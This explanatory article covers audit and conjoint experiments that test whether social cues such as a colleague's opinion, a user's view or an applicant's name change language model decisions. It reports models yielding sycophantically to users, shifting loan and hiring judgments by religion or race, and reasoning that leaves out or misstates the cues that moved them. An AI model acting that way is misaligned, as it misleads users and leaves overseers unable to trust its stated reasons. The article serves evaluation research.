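# Measuring how irrelevant social cues change language model decisions with audit and conjoint experiments

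## What are audit and conjoint experiments, and why run them on language models?

Audit and conjoint experiments measure how much a single detail affects a decision. An audit gives a decision-maker two cases that are identical except for one detail and compares the two decisions. A conjoint experiment randomly varies many details at once and estimates the effect of each from a large number of choices. Social scientists developed both methods to study people, and researchers now also apply them to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

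Suppose an airline gives a model two applications for a pilot's job and asks which candidate to hire. This input text is called the prompt. A second prompt is identical except for an added line saying that a colleague on the hiring panel prefers the second candidate. If the model picks the first candidate without the line and the second candidate with it, the decision has flipped. In *Who Has the Final Say?*, Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model compared the profiles of two candidates for a long-haul pilot job and named the more suitable one. In some conditions, the researchers then told it that one other person, or a group of eight, preferred the opposite candidate, and asked for its final choice.

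The colleague's opinion is a social cue, a detail about what some person or group thinks, wants or is, rather than a fact of the case. Whether a model should ignore it depends on what the colleague knows, so a cue is irrelevant only by some stated standard. Sycophancy is a related idea, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It only partly overlaps with the influence of social cues, because the colleague may be someone the user just mentions.

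### Paired tests in housing and hiring

Asking people what sways them works badly on sensitive matters. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, describes audits as a way to test for discrimination where survey questions tend to draw socially acceptable answers. Ordinary statistics are also hard to interpret, because the person making a decision often knows more than the researcher. An employer sees more of an applicant than any researcher's records hold, so a gap in hiring rates between two groups might reflect something only the employer saw. In a paired test, the researcher makes up the cases and so knows what differs between them.

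Activists and scholars developed this method together in the New York housing market. According to Oh and Yinger's *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (2015), the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan conducted the earliest published housing audits in 1953 and 1954. A Black tester asked a broker about a certain type of apartment and left, and then a white tester made the same request. The committee visited 27 firms this way and recorded discrimination at 22. Fair-housing groups adopted the technique in the 1960s to enforce new laws. The US housing department directed the first national study in 1977, and the Supreme Court upheld audits as an enforcement tool in 1982.

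British sociologists applied the idea to jobs. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) traces this work from a study W. Daniel published in 1968, in which matched actors posed as applicants, to the written applications that Jowell and Prescott-Clarke sent to employers in 1969. Researchers call the written form a correspondence experiment. Using actors is open to a serious objection, because two actors never match in every respect and those who know the study's purpose may unintentionally act in ways that produce the expected result. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman called the lack of a defensible standard for matching testers the Achilles heel of the in-person method. Written applications address these problems because the researcher controls every word and can publish the letters for others to inspect.

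In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They chose first names that were distinctively white or distinctively African-American in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago whether they perceived the names that way. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned a white-sounding name to one résumé in each pair and a Black-sounding name to the other. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so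 a white name raised it by as much as roughly eight more years of experience.

In that study, nobody got a callback from 83% of the advertisements, so most individual comparisons showed no difference, and the effect is visible only in the callback rates. The researchers varied names rather than race itself. Some employers may have missed the signal, and others might have read social class into it, though Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this and found little sign of it. The study also measured callbacks rather than job offers.

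Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), applied the method to particular companies. They sent over 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 firms, with four pairs of applications for each job and up to 125 jobs per firm. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The evidence of discrimination was strong enough at 23 firms that the researchers expected no more than about one of them to be a false alarm. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some firms favored men and others favored women. Detecting these differences between firms required repeated tests of the same employer, which is also a reason to test each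 language model separately before averaging over several.

### Conjoint analysis

Bertrand and Mullainathan could express the effect of a name in years of experience only because experience also varied across the résumés. Conjoint experiments are designed mainly to make this kind of comparison.

The term "conjoint" comes from "conjoint measurement," a topic in 1960s mathematical psychology concerning how separate factors combine into an overall judgment. *Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) dates the method's modern use to a 1971 article by Green and Rao, after which it spread through marketing. It appealed to marketers because customers could judge a car or a hotel on paper before anyone had built it. Sociologists developed much the same method, called the "factorial survey." Respondents in those early studies often worked through dozens of printed profiles,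 and analysts had to assume beforehand how the attributes could interact.

Computer surveys removed the need for printing. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) then removed the need for many of the assumptions. It showed that if a computer draws each attribute at random, simple comparisons of averages recover the effect of each attribute, whatever procedure respondents use to decide. The paper named this effect the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average change in the probability that a profile is chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. Political scientists adopted the method quickly. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes it as a widely used tool in political science and beyond, with a settled vocabulary. Respondents choose between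 profiles. A profile is a list of attributes, such as party or education, and the values an attribute can take are its levels.

In one of the 2014 examples, Americans chose between two invented presidential candidates, each with eight attributes. Six attributes, including religion, profession and age, had six levels, and the other two, gender and military service, had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. Each respondent saw twelve of them, in six pairs. With many respondents, this is enough to estimate the effect of an attribute such as religion, because Mormon and Catholic candidates both come with a random mix of ages, incomes and professions. Any systematic difference in how often respondents choose them must come from religion. In the second example, respondents played immigration officials and chose which of two applicants to admit, based on nine attributes that included education,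 language skills and country of origin. The researchers excluded some combinations as too unrealistic to judge, such as a doctor with no college education.

An audit has the advantage of recording real decisions. The employer believes the application is genuine and acts on it, and the investigator can then compare two letters that differ in only one detail. But an audit of one detail can't show how much it matters compared with the details the researcher didn't vary. Hainmueller and colleagues add that changing several details at once and changing only one both have drawbacks. One earlier experiment on attitudes to immigrants changed a man's face, name and country of origin together, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. Another changed a single word, "low" or "high" before "skilled." This isolates the effect of that word, but every further question requires a new experiment, and respondents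 may give the word more weight than they would in a fuller description.

A conjoint experiment measures the effects of all the attributes on one scale. In the airline example, it could show whether a colleague's approval counts for as much as two years of flying, or only matters when the candidates are otherwise close. But the experiment is artificial, because the choices are usually hypothetical and the averages are taken over combinations that the researcher made up. An average effect near zero may also hide a cue that helps some candidates and harms others, much as the gender average did in the study of large employers.

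### When the subject is a language model

The reasons for testing models this way resemble the original reasons for testing employers. Developers and users cannot simply inspect a model's inner workings to learn why it made a decision, and asking the model is unreliable. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that models' scores on personality and attitude questionnaires often fail to predict how the same models behave in interactive tasks.

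In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied the résumé experiment to language models almost unchanged. They began by having a model rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The ratings differed somewhat between groups, but those differences could have reflected real differences in qualifications. So the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and similar hints. Eight models then rated the versions from 1 to 5. The hints shifted the ratings moderately in favor of women and minorities, though other studies of models report shifts the other way.

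Researchers have also run conjoint experiments on language models. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) gave GPT models the role of the immigration official, with the same nine attributes and 10,000 random scenarios. Some of the newest tests concern shopping. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a model chooses between product cards, one of which carries the line "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." A control version replaces that line with a neutral sentence about an identification code on the housing, to check whether any extra sentence would affect the choice.

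In one respect, a model is a better test subject than an employer, because it can assess each application with no memory of the others. Riach and Rich point out that a firm would notice two identical letters, so researchers vary the style and rotate the styles between groups to cancel out their influence. When a tester uses a model's API, the channel by which programs send it prompts, each call starts with no record of earlier ones unless the tester includes that text. The tester can therefore submit the same application thousands of times, with and without the colleague's remark, and no version affects the response to another. Lin advises against testing through ordinary chat websites, which may store memories or custom instructions between sessions.

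The answers still vary from call to call. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable one. At a temperature of zero the output should in principle be fixed, but Lin warns that it can still change because of tiny differences in computer arithmetic, changes to the provider's equipment, or unannounced updates. Many recent models also have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and a result at one setting may not hold at another.

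A single flip is therefore weak evidence. In the baseline runs of Arlinghaus and colleagues, where nobody offered an opinion, GPT-4o's final selection differed from its own suitability judgment in 16 of 1,191 runs. To show that a colleague's remark has an effect, an experiment must find such differences more often with the remark than without it. The effect must also be larger than that of trivial changes in layout. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgments shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)."

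A thousand answers from one model can be mistaken for answers from a thousand respondents. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a companion paper to Lin's workflow, lists this confusion among the standard threats to such research. Suppose a model picks the colleague's favorite in 500 of 1,000 runs. The textbook formula gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin describes only how one version of one model answers one prompt. The result provides no information about other models, and very little about what this model would do with another pair of pilots or a differently worded remark. To find out, the tester needs more cases, wordings and models, rather than more runs of the same prompt. Kline and colleagues faced the same problem. They could send a thousand applications to a single company, eight for each of 125 jobs, and learn a great deal about that company,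 but they needed 108 companies to draw conclusions about large employers.

A paired test can show that a social cue changes a model's decisions, but it cannot show why on its own. When a person gives in to eight colleagues, psychologists may speak of a need to belong or of trust in the group's judgment. *From Prompts to Constructs* cautions that, in a model, a phrase such as "everyone agrees" may only raise the probability of words that go with agreement. Training can also teach a model to agree, because developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. "Conformity" in a model is therefore the name of a pattern in its decisions, and an employer who relies on those decisions has reason to care about the pattern whichever explanation is right.

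A model may also change during a study. Providers update models without changing their names, and Lin points to large differences in performance between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. A result reported for "GPT-4" without a version or date is therefore hard for others to check.

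## When is a social cue irrelevant to a decision?

A colleague's remark may change which of two pilots a model chooses. That colleague could have flown with both candidates, or could have picked a name without reading their files. The change in the model's choice looks the same in both cases, so a tester needs a standard for how much the remark should count before calling the change a fault.

A standard for judging whether a social cue is irrelevant can come from how the tester built the cue, the rules of a profession, the law, or the probability that the speaker is right.

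### Construction, rules and law

The safest way to ensure that a cue is irrelevant is to generate it at random and tell the model so, as experiments with random anchors do. If a prompt explains that a random draw produced the number 65, the number has no bearing on the price of a house, and any effect it has on the model's estimate is an error.

Making ordinary text irrelevant takes more work. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short passages about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral dilemmas. They excluded passages about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from their usual duties. They also added the word "Later" between the passage and the dilemma. Unpleasant passages still made models less likely to choose the action that follows a common moral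 rule. In one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the probability fell by more than 30 points even in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But neutral passages also lowered it, and the gap between unpleasant and neutral passages was not much more than 10 points in any model. Much of the large drop in Llama 3.2 3B therefore came from adding a passage of any kind.

Some professions have rules about what may change a judgment. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator, audit evidence must be relevant and reliable. Information from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than information from inside it, and asking the company's staff is not sufficient on its own. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) puts models in the role of an auditor and concludes from rules like these that a client's unsupported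 disagreement should carry no weight in either direction. A comment from the partner who supervises the audit is a legitimate input but not evidence about the accounts, so the estimate should change only if the partner gives a new reason. Wang's benchmark is a little stricter than AS 1105, under which the staff's answers still have some value as evidence. Testers can apply the benchmark without knowing the right answer. Wang's cases have no right answer, but an estimate that moves after a bare objection from the client is still a fault.

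The law can forbid the use of a cue even if it is informative. US law forbids employers to reject applicants because of their race, even if the employer believes that race predicts performance. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore treat the callback gap they found as discrimination without first showing that names carry no information about productivity.

### How far should an opinion move a belief?

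Few rules or laws cover a colleague's opinion about a pilot. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can serve as the standard in such cases. Under it, an opinion should change a belief only to the extent that the speaker is reliable.

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, A and B, and is 70% sure of A. A bystander who is right 60% of the time on such questions says B. The probability that A is correct and the bystander is wrong is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that B is correct and the bystander is right is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Given that the bystander said B, the probability of A is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%. The model should be less confident but still choose A.

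If an expert who is right 80% of the time says B instead, the two probabilities become 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so belief in A should fall to 0.14 / 0.38, or about 37%. Changing the answer to B is then correct.

Disagreement should change the model's answer only when the speaker's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. If both are 70%, the model should end up at exactly 50%. A speaker who is right half the time should not change the model's confidence at all, so by this standard that speaker's opinion is irrelevant. Counting how often the model changes its answer therefore measures the error only roughly. If the bystander's remark cut the model's confidence from 70% to 51%, the model would have greatly overreacted without changing its answer.

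The calculation assumes that the speaker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. With groups, it also matters whether the speakers' mistakes are related to each other. If eight bystanders, each right 60% of the time, form their opinions independently and all say B, belief in A should fall to about 8%. If seven of them are repeating the eighth, it should stay at 61%. Unless the prompt specifies which is the case, a very wide range of responses to "eight colleagues prefer the other candidate" is defensible.

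### Informational and normative influence

Bayes' rule treats an opinion only as information, but people also yield to others' opinions for other reasons. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard defined informational influence as influence to accept what another person says as evidence about reality, and normative influence as influence to conform to what others expect. Someone under normative influence may go along with a group while privately thinking it is wrong.

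Deutsch and Gerard ran a version of Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a student judges the length of lines after other people have unanimously given a wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with three confederates of the experimenter made an average of 7.1 errors in the group's direction. When partitions separated the students and they answered by pressing buttons, the average fell to 5.9. Asch's control participants, who judged alone, made less than one error on average. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people may treat others' judgments as evidence even when nobody is watching them. The test was imperfect because some students didn't realize that their answers were anonymous. When the researchers made the students a team by offering theater tickets to the most accurate groups, errors in the anonymous setting more than doubled, to 12.5. Nearly half of these students mentioned feeling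 an obligation to the others.

It is unclear how this distinction applies to language models. Wang argues that a model has nothing to gain or lose, so any influence on it must be informational. But training that rewards agreement could produce behavior that works like approval-seeking, even in a model with no need to belong. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this by changing the audience, much as Deutsch and Gerard had. They told four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers about equally in both conditions, which counts against approval-seeking as the main cause. However, both prompts also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged it from trying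 to please the user even when the user would see the answer.

### What else a cue implies

A cue may also change what the reader infers about the rest of the case. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, illustrate this with a survey in which respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support using force against it. One version calls the country a democracy, and the other says it is not. The researchers want to measure the effect of democracy, but respondents who read the word "democracy" also tend to imagine a country that is richer and more likely to be Christian and an American ally, so the difference in support between the versions may reflect these beliefs too. Two versions are information equivalent if they leave respondents with the same beliefs about the background of the case.

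Dafoe and colleagues check for this with placebo tests, in which they ask respondents about background features that the cue shouldn't affect. In a survey of 3,080 Americans, they asked about ten such features, including the country's region, religion and oil reserves. They asked about each feature as it was ten years earlier, so that respondents wouldn't treat the answers as results of democracy. When the researchers took no further precautions, respondents' beliefs about all ten features differed between the versions.

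They then tried three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about any particular country did almost nothing. Specifying the country's trade and alliances helped with those features and closely related ones, but not with others. Dafoe and colleagues count conjoint experiments as an elaborate form of this remedy. The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the bullet hits his shoulder and the democracy survives. But in another survey, about a job with subsidized childcare, a lottery for the places reduced the differences in background beliefs without removing them, perhaps because winners inferred that the firm offered many places.

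These problems don't always overturn a result. In the survey about nuclear weapons, all the designs led to the conclusion that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

In the airline example, a model may infer from the colleague's remark that the second candidate interviewed well. A tester can check this by asking the model how each candidate probably did in the interview, in separate calls with and without the remark. The tester can also state in the prompt that the colleague chose by tossing a coin, which makes the preference irrelevant. But colleagues rarely choose this way, so an employer would learn less from this test about how ordinary remarks affect the model.

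Names raise the same difficulty, because people infer other traits from them. Dafoe and colleagues compared what respondents assumed about welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. Adding a rating of each applicant's work removed many of the differences, but respondents still guessed differently about whether the applicant had grown up poor. Such inferences help explain why a name has an effect, but they don't excuse the effect under a legal standard that excludes race, because the standard also forbids acting on guesses based on race.

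### Do models discount motivated advice?

How much an opinion is worth also depends on the speaker's motives. A salesperson may know a product well and still be a poor guide to its quality. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models take a speaker's motives into account.

In the first experiment, a guessing game, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in noisy images. They then saw another player's number and could revise their own. The prompt described that number either as advice, which could be deliberately misleading, or as the answer the other player had actually submitted, which the model had secretly observed. Both models moved further toward secretly observed answers than toward advice, as people do, and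 further when the players shared the reward than when they competed. Asking the models to reason in writing first made them more suggestible. They then moved over 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four conditions, compared with 34% to 37% for people.

Next, Wu and colleagues had ten language models judge financial, medical and property recommendations from 16 speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they would earn if the listener agreed. They compared these judgments with a Bayesian model of a listener who assumes that speakers weigh their own gain against the listener's, fitted to each language model's own ratings of the speakers' trustworthiness and incentives. GPT-4o's judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the predictions, and those of three other large models had correlations between 0.79 and 0.88. Correlations were lower for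 three models built for extended reasoning, at 0.33 to 0.72, and lower still for small models. However, correlation only shows whether a model gets the relative differences between speakers about right, so a model whose judgments shifted twice as far as they should for every speaker would have the same correlation.

The third experiment replaced these simple descriptions with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to between roughly zero and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised most of the correlations, though none above 0.31, and the fit was better for short transcripts than for long ones. The most obvious explanation is that the models give less weight to motives when there is a lot of other text. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may also have been responding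 to signs of the speaker's competence, which the Bayesian model leaves out. All of these language models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

### Sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule

Several groups have used Bayesian reasoning to measure sycophancy. In the experiment closest to the worked example, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*) asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told the model the answer of a second, fictitious model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They calculated the first model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, and compared its final confidence with what Bayes' rule required.

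Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have when the advice contradicted its first answer, but only about 1.1 times as much when the advice agreed. By Bayes' rule, it should have switched answers only if the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence. But when the adviser was 60% accurate, it usually switched unless it was at least 92% confident. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than a coin flip, it usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. In the worked example, this model would probably have switched to the bystander's answer.

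These figures come from runs in which the prompt hid the model's first answer. When the prompt showed that answer, the same model changed it after contrary advice 39% of the time instead of 85%.

Real users don't come with a stated accuracy, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of a user's opinion with the effect of a third party's. Models estimated the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If the estimate shifts more for the user than for the third party, *BASIL* counts the difference as sycophancy, assuming that the user knows no more than the third party. It measures shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the outcome happens to the probability that it doesn't.

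A third party's opinion shifted GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.32, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.08. In Llama 3.2 3B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, but attributing it to the user added 0.62, enough to move a belief from 50% to 65%. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift was therefore a response to hearing anyone's opinion, while Llama's was specific to the user. A simple before-and-after test would find sycophancy in both models because it doesn't separate these two effects.

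Atwell and colleagues also measured whether sycophancy made the models less rational. They asked each model for its initial belief and for how likely the evidence in the case would be if the outcome were true or false, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what it should believe after seeing the evidence. The user's opinion generally moved a model further from that value if it had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually moved it closer if it had underreacted. A weakness of this benchmark is that it leaves out the user's opinion even when that opinion is a good reason for the model to change its belief.

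Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, try to make the user's opinion uninformative by design. They chose 349 factual claims on which a user is unlikely to know anything that a model doesn't, and generated over 11,000 prompts that varied how convinced the user seemed. They dropped any prompt in which either of two judge models found substantive new evidence. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, in log-odds. If the opinions really carry no information, the correct score is zero. Among the flagship models of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in ordinary conversation, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, meaning that its expressed belief moved about 28% as far as the user's. When users instead assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the flagship models scored between 17 and 70.

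*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. In the study, 45 people read conversations in which one model tried to persuade another, and on average they found the changes in belief fairly reasonable. The paper reports no significant evidence that the changes contradict Bayesian principles. But this evidence rests on readers' impressions, and readers cannot calculate how far an argument should have moved the model.

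### Is everything in a prompt evidence?

A model often has no information about a case beyond what is in the prompt. People usually mention things for a reason, so a model that gives weight to a colleague's remark is interpreting the prompt as a sensible person would. On this view, an experimenter who adds a worthless remark has made the prompt misleading, and the model's response to the remark is not an error.

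Shapira and colleagues provide the best support for this view. They argue that giving in to a user's false claim is one case of a generally useful process, in which models revise their answers in light of new information. The models they tested followed false claims from apparently credible sources far more often than false claims from the user, and followed a source more often the higher its stated accuracy. Models that resist the user's suggestions also tend to resist those from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, and adopted a credible source's suggestions 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggestions were correct. When the researchers disabled 1,000 of the weights that support sycophancy in two small open models, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable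 sources. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore just be unresponsive to suggestions in general, which a test with only misleading cues cannot detect.

Even when a remark is evidence, a model can give it too much weight. A model that is 95% sure of A should still be 83% sure after an expert with 80% accuracy says B. The expert's advice would justify a switch only if the model had been less sure to begin with. In the DeepMind experiment, the prompt made clear that one adviser was right only half the time, and Gemma often switched anyway, which a charitable reading of the prompt doesn't explain.

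The source of a claim can also be an irrelevant cue. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, consistent with the results of Atwell and colleagues. Users may know more than a stranger about their own lives, but that is no reason to trust them more on multiple-choice exam questions. A no-source control, in which the same answer appears without a named speaker, helps separate the effect of the speaker from that of the claim.

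Some behavior doesn't look like a response to evidence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning argues for one conclusion but whose final answer is the opposite. If the user's opinion had worked as evidence, it should have changed the reasoning too. These models are more like the student who repeats what the group says without believing it. When a law or professional rule excludes a cue, it doesn't matter whether the cue was informative.

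Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight to give the many signals in between, such as a user's confidence or claimed expertise, because the answer depends on the model's intended role and on what is at stake. Anyone running the pilot test has to decide beforehand how much the colleague's preference should count, and include in the prompt whatever the model needs to know to reach the same view.

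## How does a paired test show that a cue changed a decision?

Researchers who have compared models' explanations of their decisions with the results of paired tests have found that the explanations often leave out the cue that changed the answer. So once a tester has decided how much the colleague's preference should count, asking the model is not a reliable way to learn how much it did count. Neither is searching for the colleague's name in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

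### Do models report the cues that moved them?

The usual check is to plant a hint in an exam question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. In that study, hints such as an expert's supposed answer shifted models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

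Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was lowest for hints that applied social pressure, at 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the answer before. The rate was 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission.

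These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. The figures above come from a judge model that classified whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second classifier, which accepted certain keywords as sufficient, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion. So the reasoning usually mentioned the professor, but often presented the answer as based on something else. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6% of the final answers.

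Where and how a cue appears also affects whether a model's reasoning reveals its influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings. Some prompts summarized these leanings, while others required the model to infer them from raw material such as emails. When an answer followed the user's leanings, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor it if they had to infer the leanings. They were also less likely to record one if the material came from a software tool instead of the user's message. In an airline's hiring system, the colleague's remark could easily arrive in a retrieved email, and the model's reasoning would then be least likely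 to reveal its influence.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models directly whether a cue had changed their answer. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added the user's opinion. They sampled ten answers with the opinion and ten without to measure its effect. They then showed the model one of its answers and asked whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. Qwen3-8B almost always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always said no, regardless of whether the opinion had made a difference. When the researchers instead asked why the model had given its answer, both models almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations as an outside observer, attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time, including in the half of cases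 where removing the opinion made little or no difference.

Training on the results of thousands of such experiments made models better at predicting their own behavior. But a second model trained on the same results predicted the first model's behavior just as well, so Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that models have special access to the causes of their answers.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation is hard to do without writing down the steps, but a model can follow a colleague's preference without mentioning it.

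*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses paired tests to find these omissions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the version it rejected and as acceptable in the version it approved. Where the two decisions differed, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a reason.

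### Building the versions

A paired test starts with a set of cases, such as 200 pairs of pilots, some with a clear favorite and others evenly matched. The tester then writes several versions of each case and submits each version in a separate call.

| Version | Text added to the case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Gives the decision without the cue |
| Plain repeat | None | Shows how often the decision changes by chance |
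| Filler control | A neutral sentence of the same length | Shows the effect of any extra text |
| Remark for the first candidate | "A colleague on the panel prefers the first candidate." | Shows the effect of the cue |
| Remark for the second candidate | The same sentence, naming the second candidate | Shows the effect of the cue in the other direction |

The last two versions differ in a single word, so comparing them cancels out the effect of the extra text. It also prevents the common error of counting random flips as effects of the cue. If the colleague always preferred the candidate that the model rejected in the baseline, every flip would go towards the cue, including random ones that repeating the baseline prompt would also have produced. Young's experiment has a mild form of this problem, because all the hints pointed to wrong answers and each model answered each question without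 a hint only once. Its counts of influenced answers therefore include any that would have changed to the hinted option anyway.

The tester should also present each case with the candidates in both orders. A model may favor whichever candidate comes first, and a remark about the second candidate would then have to overcome that preference as well. The result can also depend on whether the model may declare a tie.

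The remark needs several wordings, because one sentence is a poor basis for conclusions about colleagues' opinions in general. In their résumé experiment, Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions by having GPT-4 translate them into a foreign language and back, which changed "teacher" to "educator" and "fit" to "suitability." Across four such variants, the effects of race and gender on GPT-3.5's ratings varied only slightly more than chance would explain. They also drew each applicant's name from a list of 20 names for that race and gender, and the choice of name made little difference.

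The same researchers checked that the models detected the cue by asking them for each applicant's race and gender. Most models answered as intended, though some weaker ones refused or wrote nonsense. Without this check, finding no effect could mean either that the model detected the cue but didn't use it, or that it never detected the cue. In the airline test, the tester can check this by asking the model in a separate call which candidate the colleague prefers.

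Automated tests can easily change more than the intended cue. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose details that might affect decisions and then write them into the applications. A judge model rejected 42% of the proposed details because the rewritten applications also differed in some other way.

The tester needs more repeats per case to detect an effect in one particular case than to estimate the average effect over all cases. If the remark raises a candidate's chance of selection from 50% to 69%, for example, the tester needs about 100 answers to each version to detect this reliably in that one case. A few answers per case are enough to estimate the average. Gaebler and colleagues found that repeated ratings of one application varied by around half a point on a five-point scale, but they had enough applications to detect average differences of a tenth of a point.

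The analysis must then treat answers to the same case as related. Suppose a tester runs 50 cases 20 times each, and the differences measured within a case have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 comparisons then carry only as much information about the average effect as about 95 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5)). Gaebler and colleagues cluster their errors by the real application from which they made each set of versions. Gema and colleagues repeatedly draw random samples of scenarios, keeping all the answers to a scenario together, and observe how much the result varies.

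### Cue first or challenge later?

In the versions above, the remark is part of the first prompt. Many sycophancy tests instead let the model answer and then challenge it, for example by saying that a colleague disagrees. A common measure for these tests is the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the challenge.

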